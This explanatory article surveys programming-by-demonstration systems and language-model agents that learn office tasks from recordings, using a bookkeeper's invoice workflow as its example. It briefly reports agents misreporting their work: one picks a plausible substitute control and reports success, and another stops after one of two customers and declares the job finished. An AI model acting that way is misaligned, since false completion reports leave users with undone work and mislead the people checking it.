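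Leshed and colleagues emailed all 547 people who had stopped or never become regular users. Thirty replied, and 23 gave reasons related to CoScripter, some more than one:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| It worked inconsistently or couldn't handle part of a page | 10 |
| Their job had too few suitable tasks | 7 |
| They needed features such as inputs, loops or branches | 5 |
| They had trouble alternating actions with the script | 3 |
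| They had privacy concerns | 2 |

This is a small, self-selected sample, but active users also complained about reliability and missing features. Some of the unreliability came from the readable steps. CoScripter accepted almost any wording and guessed what it meant. If a step said to click the "Health" link and the page had no such link, CoScripter might click a random one.

A script that had gone off course could continue to the end and report success. Lau found that this confused users, few of whom watched closely enough to notice. This is worse than SMARTedit's collapse, which wasted time but didn't leave the user thinking the job was done.

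### Recorded selectors

Businesses have the same trouble with robotic process automation, commercial software that operates office programs through their user interfaces. A user records a procedure or assembles it in an editor, and a "software robot" repeats it. A typical job is copying invoice details from emails into a ledger.

For each click, the recorder saves a selector, which is a short description that identifies a control in the page structure or application window. Unlike a macro's fixed point, a selector can still find a button that has moved, but it depends on other details staying the same. Here are four possible selectors for the button that flags Norden's invoice NF-2043:

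| Recorded selector | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The button in the third row | A new invoice appears at the top | The robot flags the wrong invoice |
| The button with internal ID "btn-417" | An update gives every button a new ID | The robot finds nothing and stops |
| The button labelled "Flag for approval" in the third row | The label becomes "Request approval" | The robot finds nothing and stops |
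| The flag button in the row for NF-2043 | Next week's Norden invoice has a new number | The robot looks for last week's invoice |

The first three are problems of brittle execution. The robot has the wrong description of a button's location or appearance, and in the first case it doesn't detect the error. The fourth is a failure to generalise, which a better way to find buttons wouldn't fix. That selector might find NF-2043 through several redesigns of the page, but the bookkeeper wanted to flag Norden's invoices, not just that one.

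Some systems identify controls by their appearance instead. Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021), in *Demonstration + Natural Language*, point out that this method works even for graphics with no text label, but does not use the control's meaning. Orange flags beside different suppliers look the same, for example, so the system cannot tell them apart by appearance alone.

### Adding speech to phone demonstrations

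Sugilite, a system for Android phones, used speech to supply some of that meaning. Li, Azaria and Myers explain in *SUGILITE* that a user who gave an unfamiliar spoken command could demonstrate the task in the phone's ordinary apps. Sugilite then compared the command with the recorded actions and the structure of the screens.

For the command "order a venti cappuccino", the system matched "venti" to the choice of cup size and "cappuccino" to the choice of drink. It treated both as inputs that could change and collected the other options from the same menus, so one demonstration could teach it to order other drinks in other sizes.

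*Supporting Co-adaptive Human-Agent Relationship through Programming by Demonstration using Existing GUIs* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the system's designers, reported that the system automated repetitive tasks efficiently but called it "largely record-and-replay". In the paper's example, a user taps a restaurant called Spork in a list. The user might want Spork itself, the first entry, the cheapest restaurant, the promoted one or one that offers bonus points. If the command is just "book a restaurant", matching its words to menus can't determine which of these the user meant.

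A later version of Sugilite asked the user to explain the tap. It represented the screen as a graph of facts, such as which text contained a price and which items were next to each other, and turned the explanation into a search of that graph. For "the cheapest steakhouse", it searched for steakhouses and chose the one with the lowest price. It highlighted the intended item in red and any other matches in yellow, so the user could refine the description until it matched only the intended item.

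This is a good way to catch descriptions that are too broad. But a unique match doesn't show that the description is right, because all five explanations for tapping Spork could match the same single entry on that screen. The method helps only if the user gives the real reason.

PUMICE, the successor that began with a spoken description, also handled conditions. If a user told it to order iced coffee when it was hot, PUMICE asked how to tell whether it was hot and what to do otherwise. It could reuse the answer elsewhere, but first asked whether "hot" meant the same thing for an oven as for the weather.

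Li and colleagues tested PUMICE with ten people, six of whom had no programming experience beyond tools such as spreadsheet functions. Each person successfully taught it four tasks, such as setting an early alarm when traffic was heavy, and took 19 to 25 minutes in total. The six non-programmers averaged 23.1 minutes and the four programmers 22.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated PUMICE 6.2 for ease of use, 6.1 for naturalness and 6.9 for usefulness.

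The similar times suggest that non-programmers could use the method. The perfect completion rate is weaker evidence, because the researchers gave everyone a tutorial and asked them to keep trying until each task worked. They also had no other system to compare PUMICE with. PUMICE could make only single comparisons, so it couldn't learn a condition like "when it is cold and raining". It also couldn't watch for a condition in the background.

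### Tasks too small to repay teaching

One participant objected that teaching PUMICE was too slow unless the task was very repetitive, since he could just "do it with 5 taps". People had made the same complaint about Lau's systems. SMARTedit was originally a separate text editor, and switching to it for a quick edit took more effort than the edit itself. Some CoScripter users spent longer finding the right script than they would have spent on the task.

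The number of runs needed to break even is roughly

(time to teach + time spent on repairs) ÷ (time by hand − time to start and check each run)

PUMICE's participants took just under six minutes to teach each task. If ordering a coffee takes 30 seconds by hand and five seconds by voice, the user recovers the teaching time on the fourteenth order, provided the program doesn't break before then.

Repairs can use up much of the time saved on a larger job. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 30 minutes teaching an agent a task that takes her ten minutes a week, and then spends four minutes a week checking its work. She breaks even after five weeks. If the ledger changes every eight weeks and each repair takes 20 minutes, she loses 20 of the 48 minutes she would otherwise save between changes. If checking takes as long as doing the work herself, she never breaks even, however often the task comes up.

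### What language models change

Cypher, who built Eager and later worked on CoScripter, writes on his website that large language models have made his dream of end-user programming come true. He is especially impressed by "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and a model writes it. He has a strong case for people who want a program without learning to code, but language models don't remove every problem that the older demonstration systems had.

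Language models probably help most with brittle execution. An agent that reads the screen can recognise "Request approval" as the new name for "Flag for approval", and can close an unexpected message before continuing. But this flexibility brings back CoScripter's "Health" link problem, because an agent that can't find the right control may choose a plausible substitute and report success, which is harder to catch than a robot stopping with an error.

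Models also remove many of the limits on what a system can learn. A written skill can include loops, exceptions and conditions joined by "and", which CoScripter and PUMICE couldn't handle. A single misplaced slash no longer has to rule out every interpretation. But a model still has to guess why someone tapped Spork or flagged Norden.

Users can now read and edit what the system has learned much more easily. Lau described summaries such as "delete all hyperlinks" as a challenge for learning algorithms, and today's models write them routinely. The bookkeeper can correct a skill by changing a sentence. However, the skill is an instruction that a model still has to interpret on every run. She can't tell from "flag unusual invoices" exactly which invoices the agent will flag, so she has some of the same uncertainty as Sheepdog's administrators.

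Quicker teaching makes more tasks worth automating, particularly if the agent already knows the software and only has to learn the firm's rules. But it doesn't reduce the time needed to check the results. For a task that comes up twice a year, or one where a mistake would be expensive, the bookkeeper may still be better off doing it herself.

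## Turning a recording into a written skill

OpenAI's and Anthropic's recorders turn a workflow into a draft skill in one step, so users see only the finished draft. Several research groups have published how their own systems do this, which makes it easier to see where a draft can go wrong.

### From keystrokes to a procedure

Take one invoice from the bookkeeper's recording, number NF-2043 from Norden Freight. She clicks "Flag for approval" and later renames the file. While renaming it she types "Nordne", presses Backspace twice and carries on with "en 2043 October". A system might convert these two pieces of the recording as follows:

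| Step | Flagging | Renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Left button down, then up, at (1212, 388) | About 50 entries for keys pressed and released |
| Merge events into actions | Click at (1212, 388) | Type "Norden 2043 October" |
| Name the control | Click "Flag for approval" in the row for NF-2043 | Type "Norden 2043 October" in the file's name box |
| Group into subgoals | Part of "flag for the manager" | Part of "rename the file" |
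| Separate fixed values from inputs | Click "Flag for approval" in the current invoice's row | Type the supplier, invoice number and month |
| Add the condition | Only if the supplier is Norden Freight | Every invoice |
| Add a completion check | The status reads "awaiting approval" | The folder shows the new name |

Ordinary software can merge the recorded events. In Zhang and colleagues' ShowUI-Aloha, this software applies the backspaces so that only the final text remains. It also joins a press, a movement and a release into one drag, and deletes the extra click that the log records before a double-click.

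If the accessibility tree has no label for a control, a model has to name it from screenshots. ShowUI-Aloha draws a see-through red X on the screenshot where the click landed. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Baidu that also gives the model a screenshot from after the click, when there is one. If the later screenshot shows that an invoice's status has changed to "awaiting approval", the model can work out what the obscure orange icon that was clicked does.

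The Google Slides experiment gave only weak evidence that grouping actions into subgoals helps an agent, but the grouping makes a long procedure much easier for a person to check.

Separating fixed values from inputs is harder. "Norden" appears in both columns of the table, but it is an input in the file name, where it changes with every invoice, and a constant in the flagging rule. A model that replaced it with "the supplier" in that rule would flag everything. The writing instructions in *Work2Skill* call for this distinction, but the model still has to decide which values are fixed and which are inputs.

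The full example skill in the paper shows how hard this is. The task was to book a restaurant for ten people, look up three other restaurants in the Scranton area in case it was full, and save the top two as favourites. The skill turns the restaurant, party size, date and note into inputs, but keeps "Scranton-area" as a fixed part of the procedure. That works if the booking site covers only Scranton, but if it covers other cities, someone planning a dinner in Boston could get fallback restaurants in Scranton.

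The same instructions call for a visible check after each important change. If the model can't answer a question from the recording, it should write a check or state a limitation instead of inventing a rule.

### The resulting file

Here is what the bookkeeper's skill might look like after she has edited it:

```
---
name: process-supplier-invoices
description: Checks, flags, renames and posts new supplier
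  invoices. Use when the user asks to process the week's
  invoices. Do not use for credit notes.
---
Input: the folder of new invoices.
Take the invoices one at a time, oldest first.
```

CHECK
- If the supplier has no account in the ledger, or the bank
  details have changed, skip the invoice and tell the user.
- Compare the total with the purchase order. If they differ,
  skip the invoice and tell the user.

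FLAG
- Flag every invoice from Norden Freight, even small ones,
  because they billed us twice last spring. Flag no others.
- Click "Flag for approval" in this invoice's row. The status
  should change to "awaiting approval".

RENAME
- Use supplier, number and month: "Norden 2043 October".

POST
- Post the invoice to the supplier's account. Never pay it.
- Check that it appears there once, with the right total.

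Finish when every invoice is either posted or on a list of
skipped invoices for the user.
```

The recording can provide the button names, the order of the steps and the pattern for file names, but the bookkeeper has to provide the exceptions, the ban on payments and the reason for flagging Norden.

The description also needs care because the agent uses it to decide whether to open the skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, checked 138,133 public skill files and found that 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use the skill. In a simple keyword search, skills with sound descriptions came up first 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for skills with faulty ones. Real agents choose skills with a language model, which may handle poor descriptions better than keyword search does.

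### How much to leave to the user

ShowUI-Aloha stores a list of steps, each with a note of what was on the screen, what the user seemed to want, what the user did and what should happen next. It doesn't write a general procedure in advance. When a new task arrives, a model reads the list alongside the new instruction and adapts the steps as it goes.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer-use agents. For each task, a person recorded a variant demonstration, which shows a related task with different values, items or starting state. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system completed 217 tasks, or 60.1%. They list lower scores for other agents but acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable, since those agents had no demonstrations. In a smaller but more informative test on 30 of the tasks, the system completed 63.3% with the recorded steps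 and 36.7% without them.

In at least one of the variants, the demonstration left out the hard part. The task was to copy every file whose name ended in "failed.ipynb" to a new folder and keep the folder structure. The person only demonstrated copying one file from one folder to another, so the rule for choosing files could only come from the written instruction.

ALLOY lets the user check the conversion. One model works out the user's goals from the recorded browser actions, another finds the main stages, and a third combines their results into a diagram of subtasks. The user can reconnect, delete or reword the subtasks. If the recording was about a trip to Tokyo and the user later asks for one to Paris, one model replaces the recorded values with placeholders and another fills them in from the new request.

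In Li and colleagues' study of ALLOY, 12 people each did three web tasks, one by demonstrating it with ALLOY, one by prompting an agent and one by building the diagram by hand. Nine were satisfied with their first attempt using ALLOY, compared with seven for prompting and ten for building by hand. These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that ALLOY significantly outperformed both alternatives in capturing what users wanted. On the two harder tasks, people did rate their overall experience significantly higher with ALLOY than with prompting, at 6.1 out of 7 against 4.0. All 12 also adapted their ALLOY workflow to a similar task within two attempts, which is more encouraging for anyone hoping to reuse a recording.

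Only two of the 12 users noticed the diagram changing while they demonstrated, so it is probably better to ask users to review it afterwards. Some mistakes became visible only after the workflow ran. For example, one user saw that the agent had used the wrong departure details for a trip and reworded that subtask. ALLOY also doesn't support conditions or loops, so it could learn how the bookkeeper handles one invoice but couldn't represent her rule for flagging.

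In Baidu's system, a model writes a first draft describing the recorded steps. An expert then adds rules, marks the values that will change, runs the procedure and revises it. Xiao and colleagues tried this with a power-engineering company that uses PVsyst, a program for designing solar-power systems. In trials, the agent sometimes kept an old value when the user had asked for a different one, such as a panel tilt of 35°, so the expert added a rule that the user's values take priority. The expert also added a rule specifying which arrow button raised a number and which lowered it.

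Without the procedures, Qwen3-VL completed one of five tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed two and GPT-5.5 completed three. All three models completed every task when they had the procedures. Qwen3-VL completed only two when it had the raw recordings instead of the described steps.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each is the best of three attempts and the two published rules fix errors on tasks that were in the test. The perfect scores therefore reflect a procedure that an expert has debugged, and a first draft would probably do worse. Still, debugging a procedure is sensible, and here it added only two short rules.

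### Testing skills from 350 recordings

*Work2Skill* reports a much larger and better controlled comparison. The researchers collected recordings of 350 successfully completed tasks, 286 from OSWorld and 64 from MyPCBench, which covers personal jobs such as booking flights and preparing tax returns. For each recording, a model read the task, looked through the log, screenshots and video, drafted the skill, and went back to the recording when something was unclear. The restaurant skill took 30 such steps, including looking at 22 images.

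Four models then attempted the tasks, each using skills it had written itself. For any one model, the instructions, tools, step limit and scoring stayed the same, and only the added guidance changed. The researchers compared the skills with a list of actions from ShowUI-Aloha and with text from Demo2Tutorial, a system that turns recordings into software tutorials. On the 64 personal tasks, the average scores out of 100, with partial credit, were:

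| Model | No guidance | ShowUI-Aloha actions | Demo2Tutorial text | Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 77.48 | 75.25 | 85.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 79.27 | 81.28 | 86.20 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 37.69 | 40.61 | 44.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 26.61 | 27.75 | 34.11 |

Work2Skill raised scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points compared with no guidance. With it, GPT-5.5 fully completed 31 of the 64 tasks, up from 15. Gains on the OSWorld tasks were smaller, at 3.11 to 7.50 points.

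The restaurant task gives some idea of why. With either of the other two kinds of guidance, GPT-5.5 booked the table but didn't finish looking up and saving the alternatives, and scored 55. It scored 100 with the skill, which put the final confirmation after those steps and included a check that both favourites were still there at the end.

Guidance from a recording can also make an agent perform worse. The ShowUI-Aloha actions lowered Opus 4.8's score from 81.53 to 79.27 on the personal tasks, and lowered all four models' scores on the OSWorld tasks. The researchers kept only ShowUI-Aloha's descriptions of the actions and dropped its notes on the screen, its expected results and its planner, so this isn't a fair test of the whole system. But a simple recorder would produce just such a bare list of actions, and a capable agent may do better without one.

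All these scores come from agents attempting exactly the task that the person recorded. The researchers therefore wrote a variant of each personal task and reused the original skills. A flight to New York became a flight to Philadelphia, and a request for the three largest holdings in an account became one for the two smallest. The gains over no guidance were almost as large, at 3.93 to 8.64 points. Three of the models each fully completed six more tasks than without a skill, and the smallest model completed four more.

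This is good evidence that a skill can teach an agent to use an application even when the requirements change. It doesn't show that a model can work out an unstated rule, because the model that wrote each skill had the original task in writing and the agent that used it had the new requirements in writing. In the bookkeeper's case, the equivalent would be telling the agent to flag invoices from Norden and finding that it could locate the button. The agent wouldn't have to work out why she flagged them.

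### What the model needs in order to write a good skill

The researchers also tested which parts of the recording mattered, using GPT-5.5 on the personal tasks. Removing the selected screenshots, the names of the controls or the input log lowered the score by 5.02 to 10.63 points.

Removing the screenshots lowered the score most, to 74.64, marginally below the 74.73 that GPT-5.5 got with no skill. The model could still take frames from the video, but the screenshots were already matched to individual actions. Removing the input log, along with the labels and click marks drawn on the screenshots, caused the largest drop in completed tasks, losing 14 of the 31. A text list of actions with named controls produced better skills than video alone, though both did worse than the full recording. These results are a strong argument against choosing a recorder that saves only video.

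A short prompt that let the model decide how to examine the evidence scored 3.97 points higher than a detailed prompt that listed the stages in order.

The choice of model makes a large difference too. Skills written by GPT-5.5 raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 24.27 to 36.66, a little more than the small model's own skills did. Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.08 points. It therefore makes sense to have the strongest available model write the skill, even if a cheaper one will use it every week. The cheaper model's ability will still be the main limit on how well the job goes.

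Nobody ran these skills before the system accepted them as finished. Its final check confirms that the model read the task, gave the skill a valid name and description, and reread the file after its last edit. This check can't detect a missing step or a wrong rule.

A person reading the file may not notice them either. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes a system that extracted readable skills from records of computer use. But several models trained to choose and order these skills did worse than a baseline that used the most common skill. The bookkeeper should try her skill on a few invoices in a test ledger before she trusts it, even if it looks sensible.

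### Which written procedures help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills chosen by people, not generated from recordings, but its results are a useful guide to what a draft should contain. It used 87 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, in fields from finance to hydrology. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, and every combination improved.

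An ordinary user should expect less, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took their skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also points out that almost all the evidence for skills comes from tests that supply the right skill for each task, while a real agent has to choose from the skills its user has installed.

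The most useful skills contained specific knowledge that the agent was unlikely to work out alone. In a task about flood risk, agents improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and gave the exact commands for it raised the pass rate to 68.5%. In the bookkeeper's skill, the equivalent knowledge is the ledger's quirks and the firm's own rules, whereas a reminder to be accurate would add nothing.

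Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers compared runs with and without skills and found three causes. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, some replaced a good approach the agent would have taken without the skill, and some sent the agent to a tool it couldn't fix when something went wrong. The researchers recommend stating where a procedure applies and including a simpler fallback. This is reasonable advice, although the largest drop was only 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of the 13 drops may be due to chance.

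Long skills also seemed to help less. Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the longest skills gained 0.7. But only five tasks had skills that long, and they differed from the tasks with shorter skills, so length may not have been the cause. The bookkeeper therefore shouldn't leave out an exception just to make the skill shorter.

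Three of the agents also wrote their own skills from the task description, without a human recording. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with no skill at all. Something in the set-up other than poor content probably contributed to the drop, because the agent never opened the skills in ten of the 12 runs that the researchers examined from two of these agents.

When an agent did use its own skill, it could turn a guess into a rule. One skill for measuring a 3D scan stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two later runs used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The organisers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the guess was at least understandable.)

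The same thing could happen with "flag invoices over £2,500". An agent that later reads that line in the skill can't tell that it began as a guess about three clicks. The bookkeeper can ask the model that drafts the skill to label each rule as something she did, something she said or something it inferred, and then check the inferred rules before she saves the file.

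## Carrying out a demonstrated procedure on a live screen

The bookkeeper's ledger will look slightly different next week than it did in her recording. New invoices will push the old ones down the list, and a warning she has never seen may appear. An agent can replay her recorded actions, follow them one at a time and repair any that fail, or treat them as advice and choose its own actions based on what is on the screen.

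| | Replay | Follow and repair | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the next action | The recording | The recording, unless the last step failed | A model looking at the screen |
| An unexpected warning appears | The software stops | A model tries to close it and return to the recorded screen | A model reads it and decides what to do |
| There are twelve invoices this week, not ten | The software does ten, unless something else repeats the steps | The agent does ten | The agent may notice the other two |
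| Model use | Little or none | Several calls for each click | Usually one call for each step |

### Replaying the recorded actions

*AutoRPA* (2026) notes that scripted office robots need frequent manual updates as layouts change. Broken selectors are a common reason. *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce prototype that instead finds each button by its appearance and surroundings. The user records the task once, and for every click GPA stores the target's appearance, the nearby text and icons, and their distances from the target. A language model then names the steps and marks the typed values that can change, such as a search term. Replay needs only small models that run on the user's computer.

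During replay, GPA first searches the screen for something that looks like the recorded target. If it finds one clear match, it uses that. But every row of the bookkeeper's ledger has the same flag button, so GPA has to look at what is around each one. Suppose the words "Norden Freight" were 200 pixels to the left of the button she clicked. If the layout is now 50% wider, they should be about 300 pixels to the left. GPA starts with many guesses about the button's position and how much the layout has stretched, scores each guess by how well the nearby items fit, and narrows them down. This takes less than a fifth of a second.

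GPA then calculates its confidence by multiplying a score for how well the guesses fit the screen by a score for how closely they agree on a position. If the screen shows two Norden invoices, the guesses might fit well but be split between the two rows, which would make the confidence low. GPA clicks only if its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it waits a second and checks the screen again, and it stops after a set number of attempts.

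Zhao and colleagues compared GPA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 16 desktop tasks, such as submitting a reimbursement. Gemini received the same demonstrations as text and chose its own actions. GPA completed every task, averaging 34 seconds, while Gemini succeeded 89.4% of the time and averaged 329 seconds.

The researchers attribute Gemini's failures to small risks that build up with each step, and its success rates fit this explanation. Gemini succeeded 93.2% of the time on tasks averaging 11 recorded steps and 87.6% of the time on tasks averaging 27. If each step carries an independent risk, both rates correspond to one fatal mistake every 150 to 210 steps.

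GPA avoids this risk by never making decisions, but this also limits what it can do. In a pop-up calendar, the number of clicks needed to reach a date depends on which month is showing, so GPA can pick only the date in the recording. It would have similar trouble with the flagging rule, because it cannot check whether an invoice comes from Norden.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for when replay fails. EchoPath saves a run only after a check confirms that the result was right, and lets only typed text change on later runs. If it can't find a button, a model looks for just that button. If the wrong program is open, or a fixed step would have to change, EchoPath abandons the replay and a model plans the task from scratch.

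The researchers reran tasks at a different screen resolution to test this. Replay cut the median use of tokens, the units in which providers usually charge for models, by more than 90%. The median time fell less, by about 60%, probably because programs still need time to respond to each click. These savings are large, but rerunning the same tasks is the best case for replay.

### Following each step and repairing it

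*Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft system, keeps the recorded order of actions but uses models to carry out and check each step. It first turns every recorded action into a sentence that describes what to click, where it is and what should happen. In a task to bookmark researchers' home pages, for example, one step was to click the star at the end of the address bar, and the expected result was a "Bookmark added" box.

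One model finds the target on the screen, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the code to click it. GPT-4o then compares screenshots from before and after the click to check whether the step worked. If it didn't, a component called the backtracker tries to return to the earlier screen, perhaps by closing a pop-up or clicking the browser's back button. The agent then retries the step, stopping after a few attempts.

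Each click therefore takes at least three model calls, so this method is probably slower and more expensive than letting an agent choose its own actions. But the recording supplies the plan, so the agent doesn't have to make one, and the recording's descriptions help it locate items. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that planning mistakes cause about 41% of one agent's failures on the OSWorld tasks, and that failing to locate the right item causes another 20.5%.

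Researchers tested Instruction Agent on 20 OSWorld tasks, drawn at random from the 130 that three leading agents had all failed. With a demonstration of each task, it completed 12. It completed nine without the backtracker, and eight without either the backtracker or the check after each step. Most of the successes therefore came from the recorded steps, and checking and backtracking added perhaps four. The other agents' score of zero isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers chose tasks those agents had failed, and the agents might have solved some on a second attempt.

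The check after each step also misses some mistakes. In the published log, it skips typing and key presses, so a wrong digit in an invoice total could go unnoticed. It also tests only whether the step had its recorded effect. If the agent flags the third invoice because the bookkeeper flagged the third one, the status changes to "awaiting approval" and the step passes, even if a different invoice needed flagging. The backtracker can close a window, but it can't take back a sent email.

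*Syll* (2026) describes a looser way to follow a recording. The model receives the previous, current and next recorded steps together, and the system signals whether to advance, wait or make a repair. Waiting is useful because a slow page can look like a failed click.

### Treating the recording as advice

*UI-Mate* gives the agent more freedom. The Chinese company Tencent trained this model to use a recording as a guide and to depart from it when the screen calls for something else. The recording becomes an ordered list of subtasks, each with a goal, a completion criterion and descriptions of the actions. One of the bookkeeper's subtasks might look like this:

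- **Goal:** Post the invoice to the supplier's account.
- **Completion criterion:** The account lists this invoice once, with the right total.
- **Actions:** Open the supplier's account, click "New entry", type the invoice number and total, and click "Post".

The action descriptions include visual cues for finding each item but no screen coordinates, so the agent can't simply replay them.

A pointer tracks the current subtask. One demonstration of a game-design task contained 323 actions in seven subtasks. When the agent was on the fifth, its prompt contained the criterion and detailed steps for that subtask, but only the goals of the other six. The researchers had found that giving the model the whole recording could make it misjudge its progress and follow steps from later stages.

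When the screenshot meets the criterion, the agent reports that the subtask is complete. If n is the number of the current subtask and N is the total, the pointer then moves to

min(n + 1, N)

which is the next subtask, or the last one if there are no more. Until then it stays at n. An extra dialog box therefore doesn't put the agent out of step, as it would if the pointer simply counted clicks. But the agent itself judges whether the screen meets the criterion, and the pointer never moves back. If the agent wrongly reports that it has posted an invoice, the detailed steps for posting disappear from its prompt.

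The live screen takes priority over the recorded steps because they may not suit the current situation. They may leave out a small action such as scrolling, or mention a button that no longer exists. For example, if the ledger shows a "possible duplicate" warning for an invoice, the agent should deal with the warning first, even if the next recorded step is to click "Post".

A model won't necessarily learn to do this, because copying the next recorded step is easier and usually works. The researchers therefore trained UI-Mate on three kinds of demonstration. Most matched the screen, so the model could follow them. Some matched only partly, and the model had to correct the steps that didn't fit. Others were irrelevant, and the model had to ignore them. The researchers also hid small actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, from the matching demonstrations so that the model had to work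 them out from the screenshot. In actual use, the model receives all the recorded actions, which they found worked better.

Using a demonstration as advice requires a model call at every step. In a run on a fast server, UI-Mate's median step took about three seconds, including two for the model. A smaller version can run on a Mac, which keeps screenshots off outside servers, but it takes 10 to 20 seconds a step. GPA's replay took about 1.5 seconds per recorded step and Gemini took about 15, a tenfold difference, but replay's speed advantage over a faster agent such as UI-Mate may be closer to twofold.

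### How much the recordings helped

The researchers tested a version of UI-Mate with 27 billion weights on three sets of tasks. Each demonstration showed the exact task the agent then attempted.

| Tasks | Measure | No demonstration | With demonstration | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks | Runs fully completed | 17.2% | 35.4% | 173 → 216 |
| The same 33 tasks | Average score | 67.9 | 81.1 | 173 → 216 |
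| 30 selected OSWorld tasks | Average score | 40.3 | 65.8 | 33 → 30 |
| 10 game-development and similar tasks | Average score | 76.8 | 81.2 | 304 → 253 |

Each office task involved three to five applications, such as email, a calendar and a customer database. The agent attempted each of the 33 tasks three times. Demonstrations raised the number of complete successes from 17 to 35 out of 99 attempts. Average scores, which give credit for partial work, rose on 28 tasks.

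Demonstrations made the runs on the office tasks longer because the agent had often stopped too early without them. In one task, it had to sort six emails from potential customers and then update several systems for each promising one. Without a demonstration, it dealt with only one of the two customers it had rated "Hot" and declared the job finished. With a demonstration, it dealt with both more completely, and its average score rose from 53% to 98%. Across all the office tasks, however, the agent still failed to finish almost two runs in three, even with a recording of the whole job.

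The 25.5-point gain on the OSWorld tasks is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers picked tasks that UI-Mate had failed without a demonstration and that a stronger agent could do, which left unusual room for improvement. But they did measure the starting score afresh, with five new attempts at each task. UI-Mate succeeded in all five attempts without help on six of the tasks, so its original failures on those six were probably bad luck.

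With demonstrations, scores rose on 18 of the 30 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on four. Four of the improved tasks went from no successes to five out of five, but another task went from five out of five to none. The researchers suggest that the agent may misapply a demonstrated procedure or follow one that conflicts with the screen, so the training evidently doesn't always prevent these errors.

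The third set contained eight tasks in Godot, a program for making games, one in a note-taking program and one in a mapping program. Scores rose on four tasks, stayed at 100% on three and fell slightly on three. The written instructions were already very detailed, down to the frame rate of each animation, which may explain the small average gain. The agent had online tutorials as well as the recordings, so the recordings may not account for all of the gain.

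In one of the Godot tasks, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed a copy of the character in one level of the game. With a demonstration, it followed the recording and opened the character's reusable template to make the change there. The two operations look almost identical on screen. The bookkeeper's agent could make a similar mistake by changing the payment terms on one invoice instead of in the supplier's account.

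With demonstrations, UI-Mate used 17% fewer steps on this set, probably because it explored less. Most of the savings came on the longest tasks. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, gained a similar 5.0 points, but its average rose from 226 steps to 258. Without demonstrations, it often typed commands that replaced long series of clicks. An agent that knows a shortcut may follow a person's slower route instead.

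### Recordings of a related task

The bookkeeper will never process the same ten invoices again, so she needs an agent that can use a demonstration of a similar task. UI-Mate describes 45 recordings of people doing related tasks, only ten of which have been tried, in a pilot. The recordings helped on balance once the relevant part was repeated to match the number of items in the new task, but performance was still too unstable for a main result.

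A recording of the same task already contains the right number of repeats. This may explain some of the improvement on the office tasks, including the agent's attention to the second "Hot" customer. If the bookkeeper records three invoices and twelve arrive next week, an agent working through the list of subtasks may stop after the third invoice. She should add an instruction to repeat the steps for every invoice in the folder. Work2Skill's gains carried over when the requirements changed, possibly because its skills describe a general procedure instead of one particular run.

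Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAct*, studied demonstrations on phones. Their system describes each recorded step in a sentence that names the screen, the action and its purpose. It also notes facts that later steps will need, such as a price. For a new task, the system finds the recorded tasks with the most similar instructions and adds their steps to the model's prompt.

In live tests on 101 tasks, one demonstration raised the completion rate of UI-TARS-7B, a small model built for operating screens, from 18.1% to 32.8%. Another small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, rose from 9.9% to 21.1%. But the researchers had recorded a demonstration for each of these tasks, so the agent was probably following a demonstration of the same task, with different details at most. They had also trained both models on 2,001 tasks with demonstrations, and a model without that training might benefit less.

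Liu and colleagues report a much larger gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 19.3% to 51.7%, but these figures measure single-step accuracy. The model was given screens from a finished recording and predicted the person's next action. A click counted as correct if it landed within 14% of the screen's width from the person's click. The tasks averaged almost 14 steps, so if any wrong prediction made the task fail, a model with 51.7% accuracy would finish roughly one task in 10,000, though some of the actions counted as wrong would have worked in practice. The researchers left Gemini out of the live tests because it had completed few tasks in early trials.

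The single-step test is still useful because its demonstrations showed different tasks in the same app. Randomly chosen demonstrations raised Gemini's accuracy to 41.6%, and choosing similar ones instead added another ten points. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning how to express an action correctly, which almost any example can teach. For UI-TARS, one demonstration added 6.6 points when both the screens and the actions closely resembled the new task's, and 2.8 when neither did. A recording of the bookkeeper posting an invoice would probably help an agent post a credit note more than it would help it check a bank statement.

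### Dividing up the invoice job

The bookkeeper can use different methods for different parts of the job. Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* suggests that an agent make the decisions and call a GPA recording as a tool to do the clicking. In its example, someone asks an assistant in Slack to arrange a meeting. The assistant picks the right calendar recording and fills in the guests, date and time, and GPA creates the event.

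An agent could read each invoice, flag it if it comes from Norden, and work out the new file name. Replay could then handle the posting form, which has the same boxes every time. If GPA stopped because it couldn't find a button, the agent could look at the screen and deal with whatever had changed.

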